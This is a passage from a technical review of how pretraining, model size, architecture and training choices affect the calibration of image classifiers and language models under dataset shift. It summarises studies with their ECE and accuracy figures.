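In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ran the large test of pretraining on shifted data that these comparisons lacked. They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks. Of these, 240 started from random weights, in six architectures, and 180 started from foundation models, which are large networks with very broad pretraining. The foundation models included CLIP and SigLIP, pretrained on images with captions; DINOv2 and MAE, pretrained on images alone; and, for medical tasks, BioMedCLIP, pretrained on biomedical images and text.

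The shifts are natural, and four of the tasks are medical. One trains a classifier to grade breast density on mammograms from one type of scanner, and five of its six shifted test sets come from other scanners. Another trains a classifier to grade diabetic eye disease on one collection of retinal photographs and tests it on two others, with different equipment and patients. The other two medical tasks test on chest X-rays from a second database and on tissue slides with different staining. The non-medical tasks include recognising animals photographed by wildlife cameras in new places, and recognising everyday objects in clip art, paintings and sketches after training on photographs.

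On each task, Roschewitz and colleagues gave the classifiers trained from scratch a strong advantage by correcting their confidence with a method that sets a separate temperature for each image and is fitted partly on unrelated pictures of textures. The fine-tuned foundation models were still better calibrated on the shifted data, whichever correction they received. The difference was clearer in the Brier score than in ECE, as expected, because the foundation models were also more accurate. Roschewitz and colleagues plotted these results but did not tabulate them, so the average gain is hard to state as a single number.

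Roschewitz and colleagues attribute the better calibration of foundation models to pretraining and not to size. Among the classifiers trained from scratch, calibration tended to get worse as size increased, so size alone should have put the foundation models, which are usually large, at a disadvantage. The researchers also compared two copies of one transformer, ViT-B, and the copy that started from DINOv2's weights was better calibrated than the one that started from random weights.

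This comparison is the closest match to the claim that pretraining helps under shift, because both models had the same architecture, tasks and shifted test sets. However, it covers only one architecture and one pretrained model, and it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better accuracy. Image transformers generally need a lot of data, and some of these tasks had fewer than 40,000 training images, so the model trained from scratch may have been a poor classifier.

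Two further points limit what the study shows about robustness. Models fine-tuned from foundation models were also better calibrated on familiar data, so their lower calibration error under shift partly reflects lower error to begin with. Also, data that differ from the fine-tuning set may still resemble the pretraining data. A network pretrained on images from across the web was probably trained on many sketches and paintings, even if its fine-tuning data contained only photographs. In that case, pretraining helps by making the shifted data more familiar. The distinction may not matter to a user whose data stay within what the pretraining covered, but the benefit could disappear with images that are unusual even on the web.

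Even after pretraining, using the texture pictures to adjust the fine-tuned models' confidence considerably improved their calibration under shift. Averaging several fine-tuned models gave the best results.

### Pretraining on images closer to the task

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found that pretraining on satellite or aerial images was no more helpful for tasks on such images than pretraining on ordinary photographs. If pretraining helps by making new data less unfamiliar, pretraining on the same kind of images as the task should help more. They compared eight networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images with seven pretrained on ordinary photographs, mostly from ImageNet. They kept each network's weights fixed, trained only a linear classifier on its output, and tested it on four datasets with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five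 levels of severity.

On clear images the two groups were almost equal. The models pretrained on satellite images averaged 84.7% accuracy and an ECE of 3.4%, and those pretrained on photographs averaged 83.9% and 3.8%. At the third level of cloud, ECE rose to 40.0% for the satellite group and 24.1% for the photograph group. The satellite group had the higher ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption type and level, and the error was toward overconfidence.

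Accuracy explains little of this, because the satellite group was only slightly less accurate than the photograph group under corruption. Average accuracy over all the networks fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at the third level of cloud. If both groups were near that 34% average, mean confidence was about 74% for the satellite group and about 58% for the photograph group.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence arises because corrupting an image changes the pretrained network's representation of it too little. This representation is a list of numbers from which the linear classifier computes its confidence. If the list barely changes when cloud covers the image, the confidence barely changes either, even though the information needed for the right answer is gone. The team measured how similar the arrangement of these lists stayed when the images were corrupted, on a scale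 where 1 means unchanged. The satellite group averaged about 0.82 and the photograph group about 0.61. The networks with the most stable lists also tended to have the largest increases in ECE, though with 15 networks the link was often weak. Panopticon had stable lists but was among the networks least prone to confident errors, so stability alone doesn't produce overconfidence.

The usual remedies helped little. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images left the satellite group's ECE at 40.3% under the third level of cloud. Replacing the linear classifier with one based on Gaussian processes, a statistical method with built-in uncertainty estimates, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Discarding the least confident tenth of the predictions didn't help either, because the rest were hardly more accurate under heavy corruption.

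These results don't contradict those of Roschewitz and colleagues, because both of the main groups were pretrained. They are evidence against the narrower idea that more relevant pretraining images give better protection, but the groups also differed in network architecture, size and training method. Training on photographs often includes blurred or recoloured copies, which could prepare a network for blur and noise, while training on satellite images relied mostly on cropping, flipping and masking. Lehmann and colleagues point out these differences and do not claim that the choice of images caused the gap. They also never fine-tuned the networks, so full fine-tuning might change the result. The corruptions were simulated, but they cite EarthShift, a benchmark of real changes in region, sensor and date, in which pretraining on satellite images gave no advantage in accuracy either.

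The sixteenth network in the study had no pretraining. It used random filters to extract image features, and only its linear classifier was trained. On clear images its accuracy was 10 points lower than that of the pretrained groups, but its ECE was about the same as theirs, at 3.9%. Under the heaviest cloud its ECE was 82%, the highest of all 16, while the worst pretrained networks reached about 70%. Its design is much simpler than the others, so this comparison has the same flaw as the one between BERT and DA. Still, on clear images alone, pretraining would have seemed to make no difference to calibration.

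## What model size adds

Larger versions of a pretrained model are often calibrated about as well as smaller ones on familiar data, or slightly worse, but they are usually better calibrated on shifted data. They also tend to be more accurate on shifted data, so some of their lower ECE may come from fewer mistakes rather than better-judged confidence.

### Text classifiers

Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, compared five sizes of BERT that share an architecture and pretraining data. The smallest, Tiny, has 2 layers and 4 million parameters, and the largest, Base, has 12 layers and 110 million. They also tested ALBERT, which has as many layers as Base but uses the same weights in every layer, so it has only 12 million parameters. The two distribution shifts are from Desai and Durrett's experiments.

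| Model | Layers | Accuracy, SNLI → MNLI (%) | ECE (%) | Accuracy, Quora → TwitterPPDB (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2 | 82.1 → 47.7 | 2.61 → 19.64 | 84.2 → 86.0 | 3.06 → 8.89 |
| Mini | 4 | 86.7 → 56.6 | 3.64 → 15.61 | 88.3 → 86.3 | 2.79 → 10.03 |
| Small | 4 | 87.2 → 57.6 | 3.63 → 14.55 | 88.6 → 86.9 | 3.87 → 9.01 |
| Medium | 8 | 88.7 → 63.1 | 4.46 → 15.43 | 89.5 → 86.6 | 3.08 → 8.84 |
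| Base | 12 | 89.3 → 69.9 | 2.70 → 7.25 | 89.5 → 87.4 | 1.54 → 7.59 |
| ALBERT | 12 | 89.1 → 67.1 | 0.86 → 8.36 | 89.0 → 86.9 | 1.03 → 8.05 |

Dan and Roth measured calibration on familiar data for six datasets, and Tiny had a lower ECE than Base on four of them. The largest difference was on film reviews, 4.5% against 8.1%. Some of the differences may be noise. One test set has only 532 sentences, so even a perfectly calibrated model could show an ECE of two or three percent on it.

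On MNLI, Base's ECE was just over a third of Tiny's, although Base was no less confident. Base's accuracy was 22 points higher than Tiny's. If both models were overconfident in every bin, Base's mean confidence was only about 10 points higher, at about 77% compared with 67%.

Between SNLI and MNLI, Tiny lost 34.3 points of accuracy and its ECE rose by 17.0 points, or 0.50 for each point of accuracy lost. Base lost 19.4 points and its ECE rose by 4.6, or 0.23 for each point lost. By the same rough method as for RoBERTa and ESIM, Base's smaller loss of accuracy explains about 7.4 points of the 12.5-point difference between the two rises. The other 5.1 come from Base's confidence following its accuracy more closely. After temperature scaling on SNLI, ECE on MNLI was still 18.3% for Tiny and 4.1% for Base, so initial underconfidence can't explain Base's advantage.

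Calibration did not improve steadily with size, though. Medium was 6.6 points more accurate than Mini on MNLI, but their ECEs were almost equal. ALBERT came close to Base with about a ninth of the parameters, so the number of parameters may matter less than the number and width of the layers. But ALBERT's pretraining differs from BERT's, which could partly explain this result.

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in other text models by comparing the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. The base versions have 109 to 140 million parameters and the large ones 335 to 350 million, but both versions of each model had the same amount of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model on film reviews and tested it on restaurant reviews, then did the same from MNLI to SNLI and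 from SWAG to HellaSwag, with six runs in each case.

The large versions generally had a lower ECE on the shifted data, but their ECE was slightly higher on familiar film reviews and MNLI examples. On SWAG, they were much better calibrated on familiar data too. Xiao and colleagues suggest that larger models are more aware of their uncertainty when they reason. A simpler explanation is that accuracy on SWAG had more room to improve. This fits Chen and colleagues' account, since Desai and Durrett's BERT was much less accurate on SWAG than on SNLI.

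Size was not the only influence on calibration. XLNet's ECE rose most under shift, while ELECTRA's was among the lowest throughout. The base versions of both models have 110 million parameters and 161 gigabytes of pretraining text, but their pretraining tasks differ. Xiao and colleagues also found that models with fewer errors on shifted data tended to have a lower ECE there, so the lower ECE may reflect better accuracy rather than better confidence estimates.

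### Image classifiers

The largest study of size in image models is *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues, 2023). It covers 100 pretrained models with 3 million to about 600 million parameters. Most were pretrained on versions of ImageNet with 1.4 to 14 million images. The team avoided larger web datasets, which might have contained the test images.

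They fine-tuned the models on four collections, each made up of several kinds of image, and held one kind back as the shifted test set. PACS, for example, shows seven types of object in photographs, cartoons, sketches and artworks. They fine-tuned the models on the photographs, cartoons and sketches, then tested them on the artworks. They chose each model's training settings by its accuracy on the kinds of image used in training, since a developer wouldn't have the shifted ones.

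ECE on the shifted images fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. For a model with N parameters, this means roughly

$$\text{ECE} \approx a - b \log_{10} N,$$

where a and b depend on the dataset. Every tenfold increase in size lowers ECE by about the same number of points, b. The line can't continue indefinitely, since ECE can't fall below zero. Models with more pretraining images also had a lower ECE. A second calibration measure, which puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin, gave nearly the same results.

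Error rates on the shifted images also fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Naganuma and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better because they avoid overconfidence tied to the training styles. Their results fit the reverse explanation equally well, that larger models make fewer mistakes and ECE falls as a result.

The accuracy figures also suggest why size helps mainly under shift. ResNet-50, with 26 million parameters, and ResNet-152, with 60 million, were both about 96.5% accurate on the familiar PACS images. On the artworks, ResNet-50 scored 82.8% and ResNet-152 scored 89.2%. If a larger network is somewhat more confident on all images, its extra confidence is matched by higher accuracy on the artworks but not on the familiar images. On VLCS, which combines several sets of photographs, the larger ResNet was no more accurate under shift, so if this explanation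 is right, its calibration should be no better there.

Some models did not fit the trend. The VGG networks, an older design with 133 to 144 million parameters, and the MLP-Mixers did worse than expected for their size. CLIP, used without fine-tuning, became less well calibrated as its image network grew, but the team tried only three versions, which differed in architecture as well as size. On tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, every model was over 90% accurate with an ECE near zero, so larger models had little room to improve on smaller ones.

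### Why training from scratch gives the opposite result

Guo and colleagues found that ECE rose with network size, and Naganuma and colleagues present their own finding as a reversal of that result. But Guo and colleagues mostly trained networks from scratch and tested them on familiar data, while Naganuma and colleagues started from pretrained weights and tested on shifted data. Other experiments cover the remaining combinations of starting weights and test data.

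| Training | As size grows, ECE on familiar data | As size grows, ECE on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | rises (Guo and colleagues) | tends to rise (Roschewitz and colleagues) |
| From pretrained weights | often rises slightly (Xiao and colleagues) | usually falls (Dan and Roth; Xiao and colleagues; Naganuma and colleagues) |

On familiar data, the results mostly agree on the direction of model size's effect on calibration and differ mainly in how large the effect is. On shifted data, the direction depends on pretraining.

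Guo and colleagues' explanation for overconfidence can account for this. When a network is trained from scratch on scarce data, making it larger mostly adds unwarranted confidence. Pretraining on millions of images or a large body of text gives a larger network more to learn, and some of what it learns carries over to shifted data. Fine-tuning can also be short, which leaves less time for confidence to inflate. Dan and Roth used only two to four passes through the task data. A direct test would train networks of every size on the same tasks, both from scratch and with pretraining.

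Even without pretraining, ECE doesn't always rise steadily with size. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) describes very small image networks trained from scratch. In one family, a network with 22,000 parameters was 42% accurate and had an ECE of only 1.3%, because its confidence was low on almost every image. A network with 1.2 million parameters was 72% accurate, but its mean confidence was 83% and its ECE was 11.0%, the highest in the family. Larger networks had a lower ECE. In a second family, ECE jumped at the largest size while accuracy barely changed, as Guo and colleagues' explanation would predict.

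### Base language models

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, used Pythia, a family of eight base language models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. All eight learned from the same text in the same order, so size is far better isolated than in most comparisons. The researchers tested them on three tasks:

- **Next-word prediction.** The models predicted one token at a random point in text from the same collection as their training data. ECE was below 10% at every size, and the smallest and largest models differed little.
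- **Facts.** The models predicted the first token of a name in a passage from Wikipedia. Larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated.
- **MMLU.** The models answered multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, after seeing five worked examples. Accuracy at every size was only slightly above chance, but ECE fell with each increase in size.

On MMLU, ECE fell because the models became less confident as they grew. Their confidence moved into a lower and narrower range while accuracy hardly changed, so greater knowledge can't explain the fall. A model that gave each of the four options a probability of 25% would also have an ECE near zero, without knowing anything about the questions, so the result doesn't establish Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that larger models are more aware of their own abilities. Lower confidence is still appropriate for questions that a model can't answer,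 so calibration did improve, although the models became no more useful.

Longer training had a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues tested saved copies of the 1.4-billion-parameter model from different points in its training. On next-word prediction, ECE soon settled at a low level while accuracy kept improving. On MMLU, accuracy barely rose, and ECE kept falling but then increased at the final copy, after 143,000 steps. They mention overfitting as a possible cause but had no later copies to test. When they repeated the size comparison with four other model families, ECE fell steadily with size in LLaMA-2, FLAN-T5 and OPT, but not in the original LLaMA.

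Size helps less when models write longer text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's average uncertainty about each token it writes with its average prediction penalty on human text. The two should be equal, but the models' uncertainty was too high and grew as they wrote. In four families with up to 72 billion parameters, the gap shrank roughly as a power of model size, with an exponent of about −0.05 for encyclopedia articles and stories and −0.3 for computer code. At those rates, a model ten times as large would have a gap only 11% smaller on articles and stories, but 50% smaller on code.

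Cao and colleagues explain the slow progress by rare words. Suppose that a model which writes a token it met only once in training is likely to go astray afterwards. If the frequency of the token at rank i is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of writing such a token after training on m tokens shrinks as

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

For ordinary text, α is close to 1, which gives an exponent close to zero because more text keeps adding new rare words. For code, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3. Both exponents are close to the measured ones, but three datasets are limited evidence for the theory.

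Other measures of confidence show weak size effects or none. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found no trend with size when it measured base models' confidence by the meaning of their free-text answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how robust confidence estimates are to variations in language, and found a mild improvement with size that varied by model and by how confidence was measured.

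### Different sizes, equal accuracy

Pythia's MMLU results show that size can lower ECE without raising accuracy. Dan and Roth's TwitterPPDB results, where accuracy was nearly the same at every size, show no such effect. Base was 1.4 points more accurate than Tiny and its ECE was 1.3 points lower. This implies that both had a mean confidence of about 95%, so Base's small calibration advantage came entirely from its higher accuracy.

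Dan and Roth's results also show that the advantage of larger models depends on how developers fine-tune them. Tiny fine-tuned with softened labels and Mini fine-tuned with ordinary labels both reached 56.57% accuracy on MNLI, but Tiny's ECE was 3.7% and Mini's was 15.6%. Softened labels put 90% of the probability on the correct answer and spread the rest over the others. With softened labels for every model, Tiny had a lower ECE than Base on both shifted test sets.

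Larger chat models may be better calibrated mostly because they are more accurate. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer questions and give a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers reflect common misconceptions. Within each family, larger models were more accurate and generally had a lower ECE. Every model's median confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets of questions, so ECE fell because accuracy rose closer to that range.

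In the Qwen2.5 family, ECE on ARC fell from 49.7% for the smallest model to 2.3% for the largest, while accuracy rose from 33.7% to 91.8%. The largest model looks well calibrated on ARC, but its ECE on TruthfulQA was 12.9%. Its accuracy was 13 points lower on TruthfulQA than on ARC, but if the calibration error was all overconfidence, its mean confidence was only about 3 points lower.

Some of the models in Shen's study have similar accuracy but different sizes:

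| Questions | Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 42.9 | 41.2 |
| | Llama 3.2 | 3 | 41.6 | 42.5 |
| | Gemma 3 | 4 | 41.2 | 54.1 |
| ARC | Qwen2.5 | 3 | 75.0 | 22.9 |
| | Gemma 3 | 4 | 72.6 | 22.4 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 8 | 75.8 | 16.4 |
| ARC | Qwen2.5 | 7 | 87.9 | 4.3 |
| | Gemma 3 | 12 | 89.2 | 6.8 |

The largest model has the lowest ECE in the middle group and the highest in the other two. The table shows no consistent effect of size, but it can't rule out a small one because the models come from different companies.

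High confidence also makes the weakest models hard to correct. Shen applied temperature scaling to the stated percentages, which moves a confidence of 90% towards 50% but never below it. If a model is always more than 50% confident and less than 50% accurate, its ECE must therefore stay above

$$0.5 - \text{accuracy}.$$

The smallest Qwen2.5 model was 22.4% accurate on TruthfulQA, so temperature scaling could not bring its ECE below 27.6%, and the measured ECE was 28.3%. A method that can also shift all the confidences down reduced it to 6.0%.

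In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) compared three chat models with 8, 12 and 14 billion parameters at exactly equal accuracy. They kept only the difficult science and mathematics questions on which all three models agreed, which left each with 780 right answers and 656 wrong ones. The Brier score got worse as size increased. However, the models again came from different families, and the confidence came from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state and predict whether its answer is right. The probes were trained on easy questions, which gave them few wrong answers to learn from. When the researchers trained them on altered copies of the models that were less sure of the easy questions, the Brier score hardly varied with size. The original trend may therefore reflect how the probes were trained more than model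 size.

Comparisons of leading commercial models are even harder to interpret. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the better calibration of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, compared with open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, to scale, but the models also differ in training data and post-training. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.103 and the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.367. These models belong to the same product line, but the Brier score reflects both accuracy and calibration, so the difference cannot be attributed to calibration alone.

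## Architecture family and training recipe in image classifiers

Image classifiers with similar accuracy can differ several-fold in ECE, even after pretraining on the same images. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture was a main cause. Later studies suggest that the training recipe matters at least as much. The recipe includes the pretraining method, the form of the labels, image augmentation, and training length.

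Most of the argument is about convolutions. A convolutional network, such as AlexNet or ResNet, passes small filters across an image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. The Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and uses attention to relate every patch to all the others. MLP-Mixer also works on patches, but it has neither convolutions nor attention.

### Sixteen families on the same test sets

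Minderer and colleagues tested their 180 models, from 16 families, on 79 sets of images. These were ordinary ImageNet photographs, the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C, the rebuilt ImageNet test set, ImageNet-A, and a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions called ImageNet-R. Their main comparison covers seven families:

| Family | Architecture | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
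| AlexNet | Convolutional | None |
| BiT | Convolutional (ResNet) | Labelled images |
| SimCLR | Convolutional (ResNet) | Images without labels |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Convolutional (ResNeXt) | Social media images with hashtags |
| ViT | Transformer | Labelled images |
| MLP-Mixer | Neither | Labelled images |
| CLIP | Convolutional or transformer | Images with captions |

All the models except CLIP finished training on ImageNet. CLIP, which was not fine-tuned, matches each image to the class names. The team measured ECE before and after temperature scaling, and always fitted the temperature on 10,000 ordinary ImageNet images.

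On ordinary photographs, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the networks in Guo and colleagues' study. The three families overlapped in calibration before temperature scaling, but separated once it had removed each model's general overconfidence or underconfidence. At a given accuracy, ViT then had a lower ECE than BiT, while SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL had higher ECEs than BiT.

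Within most families, the larger models made fewer errors but had a slightly higher ECE. In one pair of ViTs, for example, the smaller model had a classification error of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%, and the larger had 11.8% and 1.7%. On a plot of ECE against classification error, each family follows its own trade-off curve as model size changes. The ViT curve lies below the BiT curve, so a BiT model of any size has a higher ECE than a ViT with the same accuracy. ResNeXt-WSL was the only family in which larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated.

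These differences in calibration are small enough that accuracy usually matters more. Minderer and colleagues calculated the expected cost to a user who either accepts a model's answer, with a cost if it is wrong, or refers the case to a person at a fixed cost. They compared a ResNeXt-WSL model with a ViT whose ECE was 3 points lower but whose classification error was 3 points higher. The ResNeXt-WSL model had the lower cost in most realistic settings.

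As corruption became more severe, ECE rose more slowly in larger models. At high severities, the effect of size reversed in most families, and the larger models had lower ECE. The reversal was clearer after temperature scaling, so initial underconfidence can't explain it. ECE also rose more slowly in ViT and MLP-Mixer than in the other families.

Part of this advantage comes from accuracy, because larger models also lost less of it. Across all the test sets, ECE and classification error rose together in every family. In some families the relation was close to a power law,

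$$\text{ECE} = a\,x^{k},$$

where x is the classification error and the constants a and k differ between families. A family with a lower curve is better calibrated at the same error rate, and this difference can't come from accuracy.

### How architecture became the suspect

Model size did not explain the gap between BiT and ViT, so Minderer and colleagues tested whether pretraining data did. They compared BiT models pretrained on ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, and JFT-300. The table gives ECE on ordinary ImageNet photographs after temperature scaling.

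| Model | ImageNet (1.3 million images) | ImageNet-21k (12.8 million) | JFT-300 (300 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 1.85% | 1.82% | 1.85% |
| BiT-R101x3 | 2.72% | 3.11% | 2.36% |

As the number of pretraining images grew more than 200-fold, the smaller model's ECE did not change, while the larger model's ECE rose and then fell. These models also differed in pretraining length, so the team trained others that varied only in the number of images or only in the number of training steps. The number of images had no significant effect. Longer pretraining lowered BiT-R101x3's classification error from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%, which again moved the model along its family's curve.

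The two best-calibrated families, ViT and MLP-Mixer, were also the two without convolutions. Minderer and colleagues therefore speculated that architecture was important, particularly the assumptions about nearby pixels that convolutions build in. They inferred this from differences in calibration that model size and pretraining data did not explain, and did not test it by training a convolutional network and a transformer with the same recipe.

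*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) points out that ViT and BiT were trained with different optimizers, Adam for ViT and stochastic gradient descent with momentum for BiT. The family comparison also contains evidence that training matters. SimCLR and BiT are both ResNets, but SimCLR, which was trained without labels, had a higher ECE at the same accuracy.

Another weakness is that the BiT experiment measured calibration only on ordinary photographs. Naganuma and colleagues found that models pretrained on more images had a lower ECE on shifted images. The amount of pretraining data could therefore affect calibration under shift even if it has no effect on familiar data.

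### Convolutional networks and transformers at similar accuracy

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, objected that earlier studies had compared new transformers with old convolutional networks. They added ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices and training methods from transformers, and Swin, a transformer that relates patches within small windows. The table shows six of their networks with similar accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Four were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and two were trained only on ImageNet.

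| Network | ImageNet-21k pretraining | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | ECE on ImageNet (%) | ECE on rebuilt test set (%) | ECE on ImageNet-R (%) | ECE on sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R152x4 | yes | 84.49 | 6.28 | 10.94 | 11.50 | 25.47 |
| ConvNeXt-B | yes | 85.53 | 2.87 | 2.91 | 2.57 | 8.87 |
| ViT-L/16 | yes | 84.33 | 1.72 | 5.52 | 2.88 | 10.56 |
| Swin-B | yes | 84.81 | 8.52 | 5.11 | 2.11 | 7.50 |
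| ConvNeXt-B | no | 83.73 | 3.33 | 5.55 | 8.18 | 22.78 |
| Swin-B | no | 83.08 | 5.08 | 5.29 | 8.72 | 22.83 |

With ImageNet-21k pretraining, ConvNeXt-B was calibrated about as well as the two transformers on shifted images and far better than BiT, the other convolutional network. A difference in accuracy can't explain BiT's high ECE on the rebuilt test set, because all four pretrained networks were between 74% and 76% accurate on it. Pinto and colleagues found that neither convolutional networks nor transformers were clearly better.

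BiT is also an exception to the pattern that larger models are better calibrated under shift. On sketches, the largest BiT model was more accurate than the smallest (41.2% versus 24.7%) but had a higher ECE (25.5% versus 18.4%). Minderer and colleagues found this benefit of size mainly on corrupted photographs and after temperature scaling, which Pinto and colleagues did not apply.

The pairs with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining suggest that pretraining data has an effect on calibration that the BiT experiment missed. On ordinary photographs, this pretraining barely changed ConvNeXt-B's ECE and raised Swin-B's. On ImageNet-R and sketches, it cut the ECE of both networks by more than half.

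The extra pretraining also raised the networks' accuracy on these images by 10 to 13 points, but that doesn't fully explain their better calibration. If ConvNeXt-B was overconfident in every bin on sketches, the extra pretraining lowered its mean confidence from about 61% to about 57% even as its accuracy rose. Initial underconfidence probably accounts for some of Swin-B's improvement, since its ECE fell from 8.52% on ordinary photographs to 2.11% on ImageNet-R. It can't account for all of ConvNeXt-B's, because both versions of that network had an ECE of about 3% on ordinary photographs but differed by 14 points on sketches.

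Pinto and colleagues also showed that a model family can look badly calibrated because it was tested on images of the wrong size. When they prepared the test images as recommended for each model, instead of using one standard method of resizing and cropping, BiT-R101x1's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 82.0% and its ECE fell from 5.1% to 1.2%, with the same weights.

### Newer networks start out underconfident

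*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older networks, ResNet-50, ViT and Swin. BEiT and EVA are transformers whose pretraining included filling in hidden parts of images. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the recent networks were more accurate but had a higher expected calibration error (ECE). For example, ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 9.4%, while ViT was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 3.8%.

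The error was mostly underconfidence. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 77%, well below its accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and ViT's to 2.1%, leaving ConvNeXt slightly better calibrated.

Under the shift to the rebuilt ImageNet test set, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points in the recent networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points in the older ones. As corruption became more severe, ECE continued to fall in the recent networks even though they made more mistakes. Hekler and colleagues attribute this to the usual drift towards overconfidence under shift, which cancelled part of the recent networks' initial underconfidence.

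Temperature scaling fitted on ordinary photographs removes this initial underconfidence, and it sometimes made calibration under shift worse. At the two highest levels of corruption, it left EVA's ECE 1.8 and 3.4 points higher than with no correction. It helped ConvNeXt on the rebuilt test set but hurt it on ImageNet-A. Even so, the recent networks still had a lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift after correction. Initial underconfidence therefore doesn't fully explain their advantage, some of which may come from their higher accuracy.

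The networks divided by generation. ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, behaved like the recent transformers BEiT and EVA, while the older transformers ViT and Swin behaved like the convolutional ResNet-50. These results don't fit the idea that removing convolutions improves calibration. The generations differ in design, pretraining, data augmentation (altering the training images, for example by cropping or recolouring them) and regularisation (discouraging a network from fitting its training data too closely). Hekler and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of these differences.

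The size of ConvNeXt's calibration error is uncertain. Hekler and colleagues measured 9.4% for ConvNeXt-B, while Pinto and colleagues measured 2.87%. Both used versions of the network from the same public library, pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection and fine-tuned on the standard one. Binning doesn't explain the difference, because Pinto and colleagues got 2.82% when they put equal numbers of predictions in each bin, as Hekler and colleagues did. The accuracies differ slightly, 86.2% against 85.5%, so the two teams may have tested different sets of weights or prepared the images differently. The difference between the two ConvNeXt measurements is larger than the gap between ConvNeXt and ViT in Hekler and colleagues' results.

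### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT on four medical image datasets: 780 breast ultrasound scans, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, and 109,309 scans of the retina. All the networks started from ImageNet weights. The team first trained only a new final layer, then the whole network, adjusting the early layers less.

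The two convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four collections. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutions suit medical images because signs of disease are often small local patterns and the images are taken in a standard way, but their experiment doesn't test this explanation. Transformers may also need more training images than these collections provide, although the convolutional networks had the advantage even on the retinal scans. On the ultrasound collection, the differences in ECE could partly be noise, because the test set is only a fraction of the 780 images.

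The team then applied 15 types of corruption to the skin photographs, including blur, noise and the black corners some skin cameras produce. This time ECE rose along with the error rate in all four networks. BEiT's ECE rose least, but ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy.

Hekler and colleagues concluded from this that the recent networks' robustness on ImageNet came from their training, especially pretraining on large numbers of similar images, and not from their architecture. The result fits that view, since the architectures were the same but the robustness was gone. But fine-tuning could also have removed the networks' initial underconfidence, in which case ECE would have risen under corruption even if they were as robust as before.

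### What individual training choices do

Label smoothing, the softening of labels that Dan and Roth tried with text, is the best-studied ingredient of the recipe. With C classes and a smoothing strength of λ, the training target for the correct label becomes

$$1 - \lambda + \frac{\lambda}{C},$$

and every other label gets λ/C. With λ = 0.1 and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the target for the correct label is 0.9001. A network that learned these targets perfectly would give about 90% confidence even to pictures it always labels correctly, so it would be underconfident on them.

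Minderer and colleagues isolated the effect of label smoothing by training EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, with different amounts of it. Before temperature scaling, models trained with some smoothing had the lowest ECE on corrupted images, and the best amount depended on how severe the corruption was. After temperature scaling, the model trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. ResNets behaved similarly. Label smoothing therefore lowered confidence overall, which can help at a particular level of shift, but it did not make confidence follow accuracy more closely.

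Roschewitz and colleagues extended this kind of test to natural shifts. They trained each architecture with five objectives, including label smoothing and entropy regularisation, which rewards a network for spreading its probability over several labels. When training started from scratch, combining these two gave the lowest uncorrected ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks and halved ECE on two. With foundation models, the combination was best in six of the eight. It often worsened calibration on familiar data, as a general cut in confidence would. Once the team corrected the confidence after training, no objective was consistently better than ordinary training.

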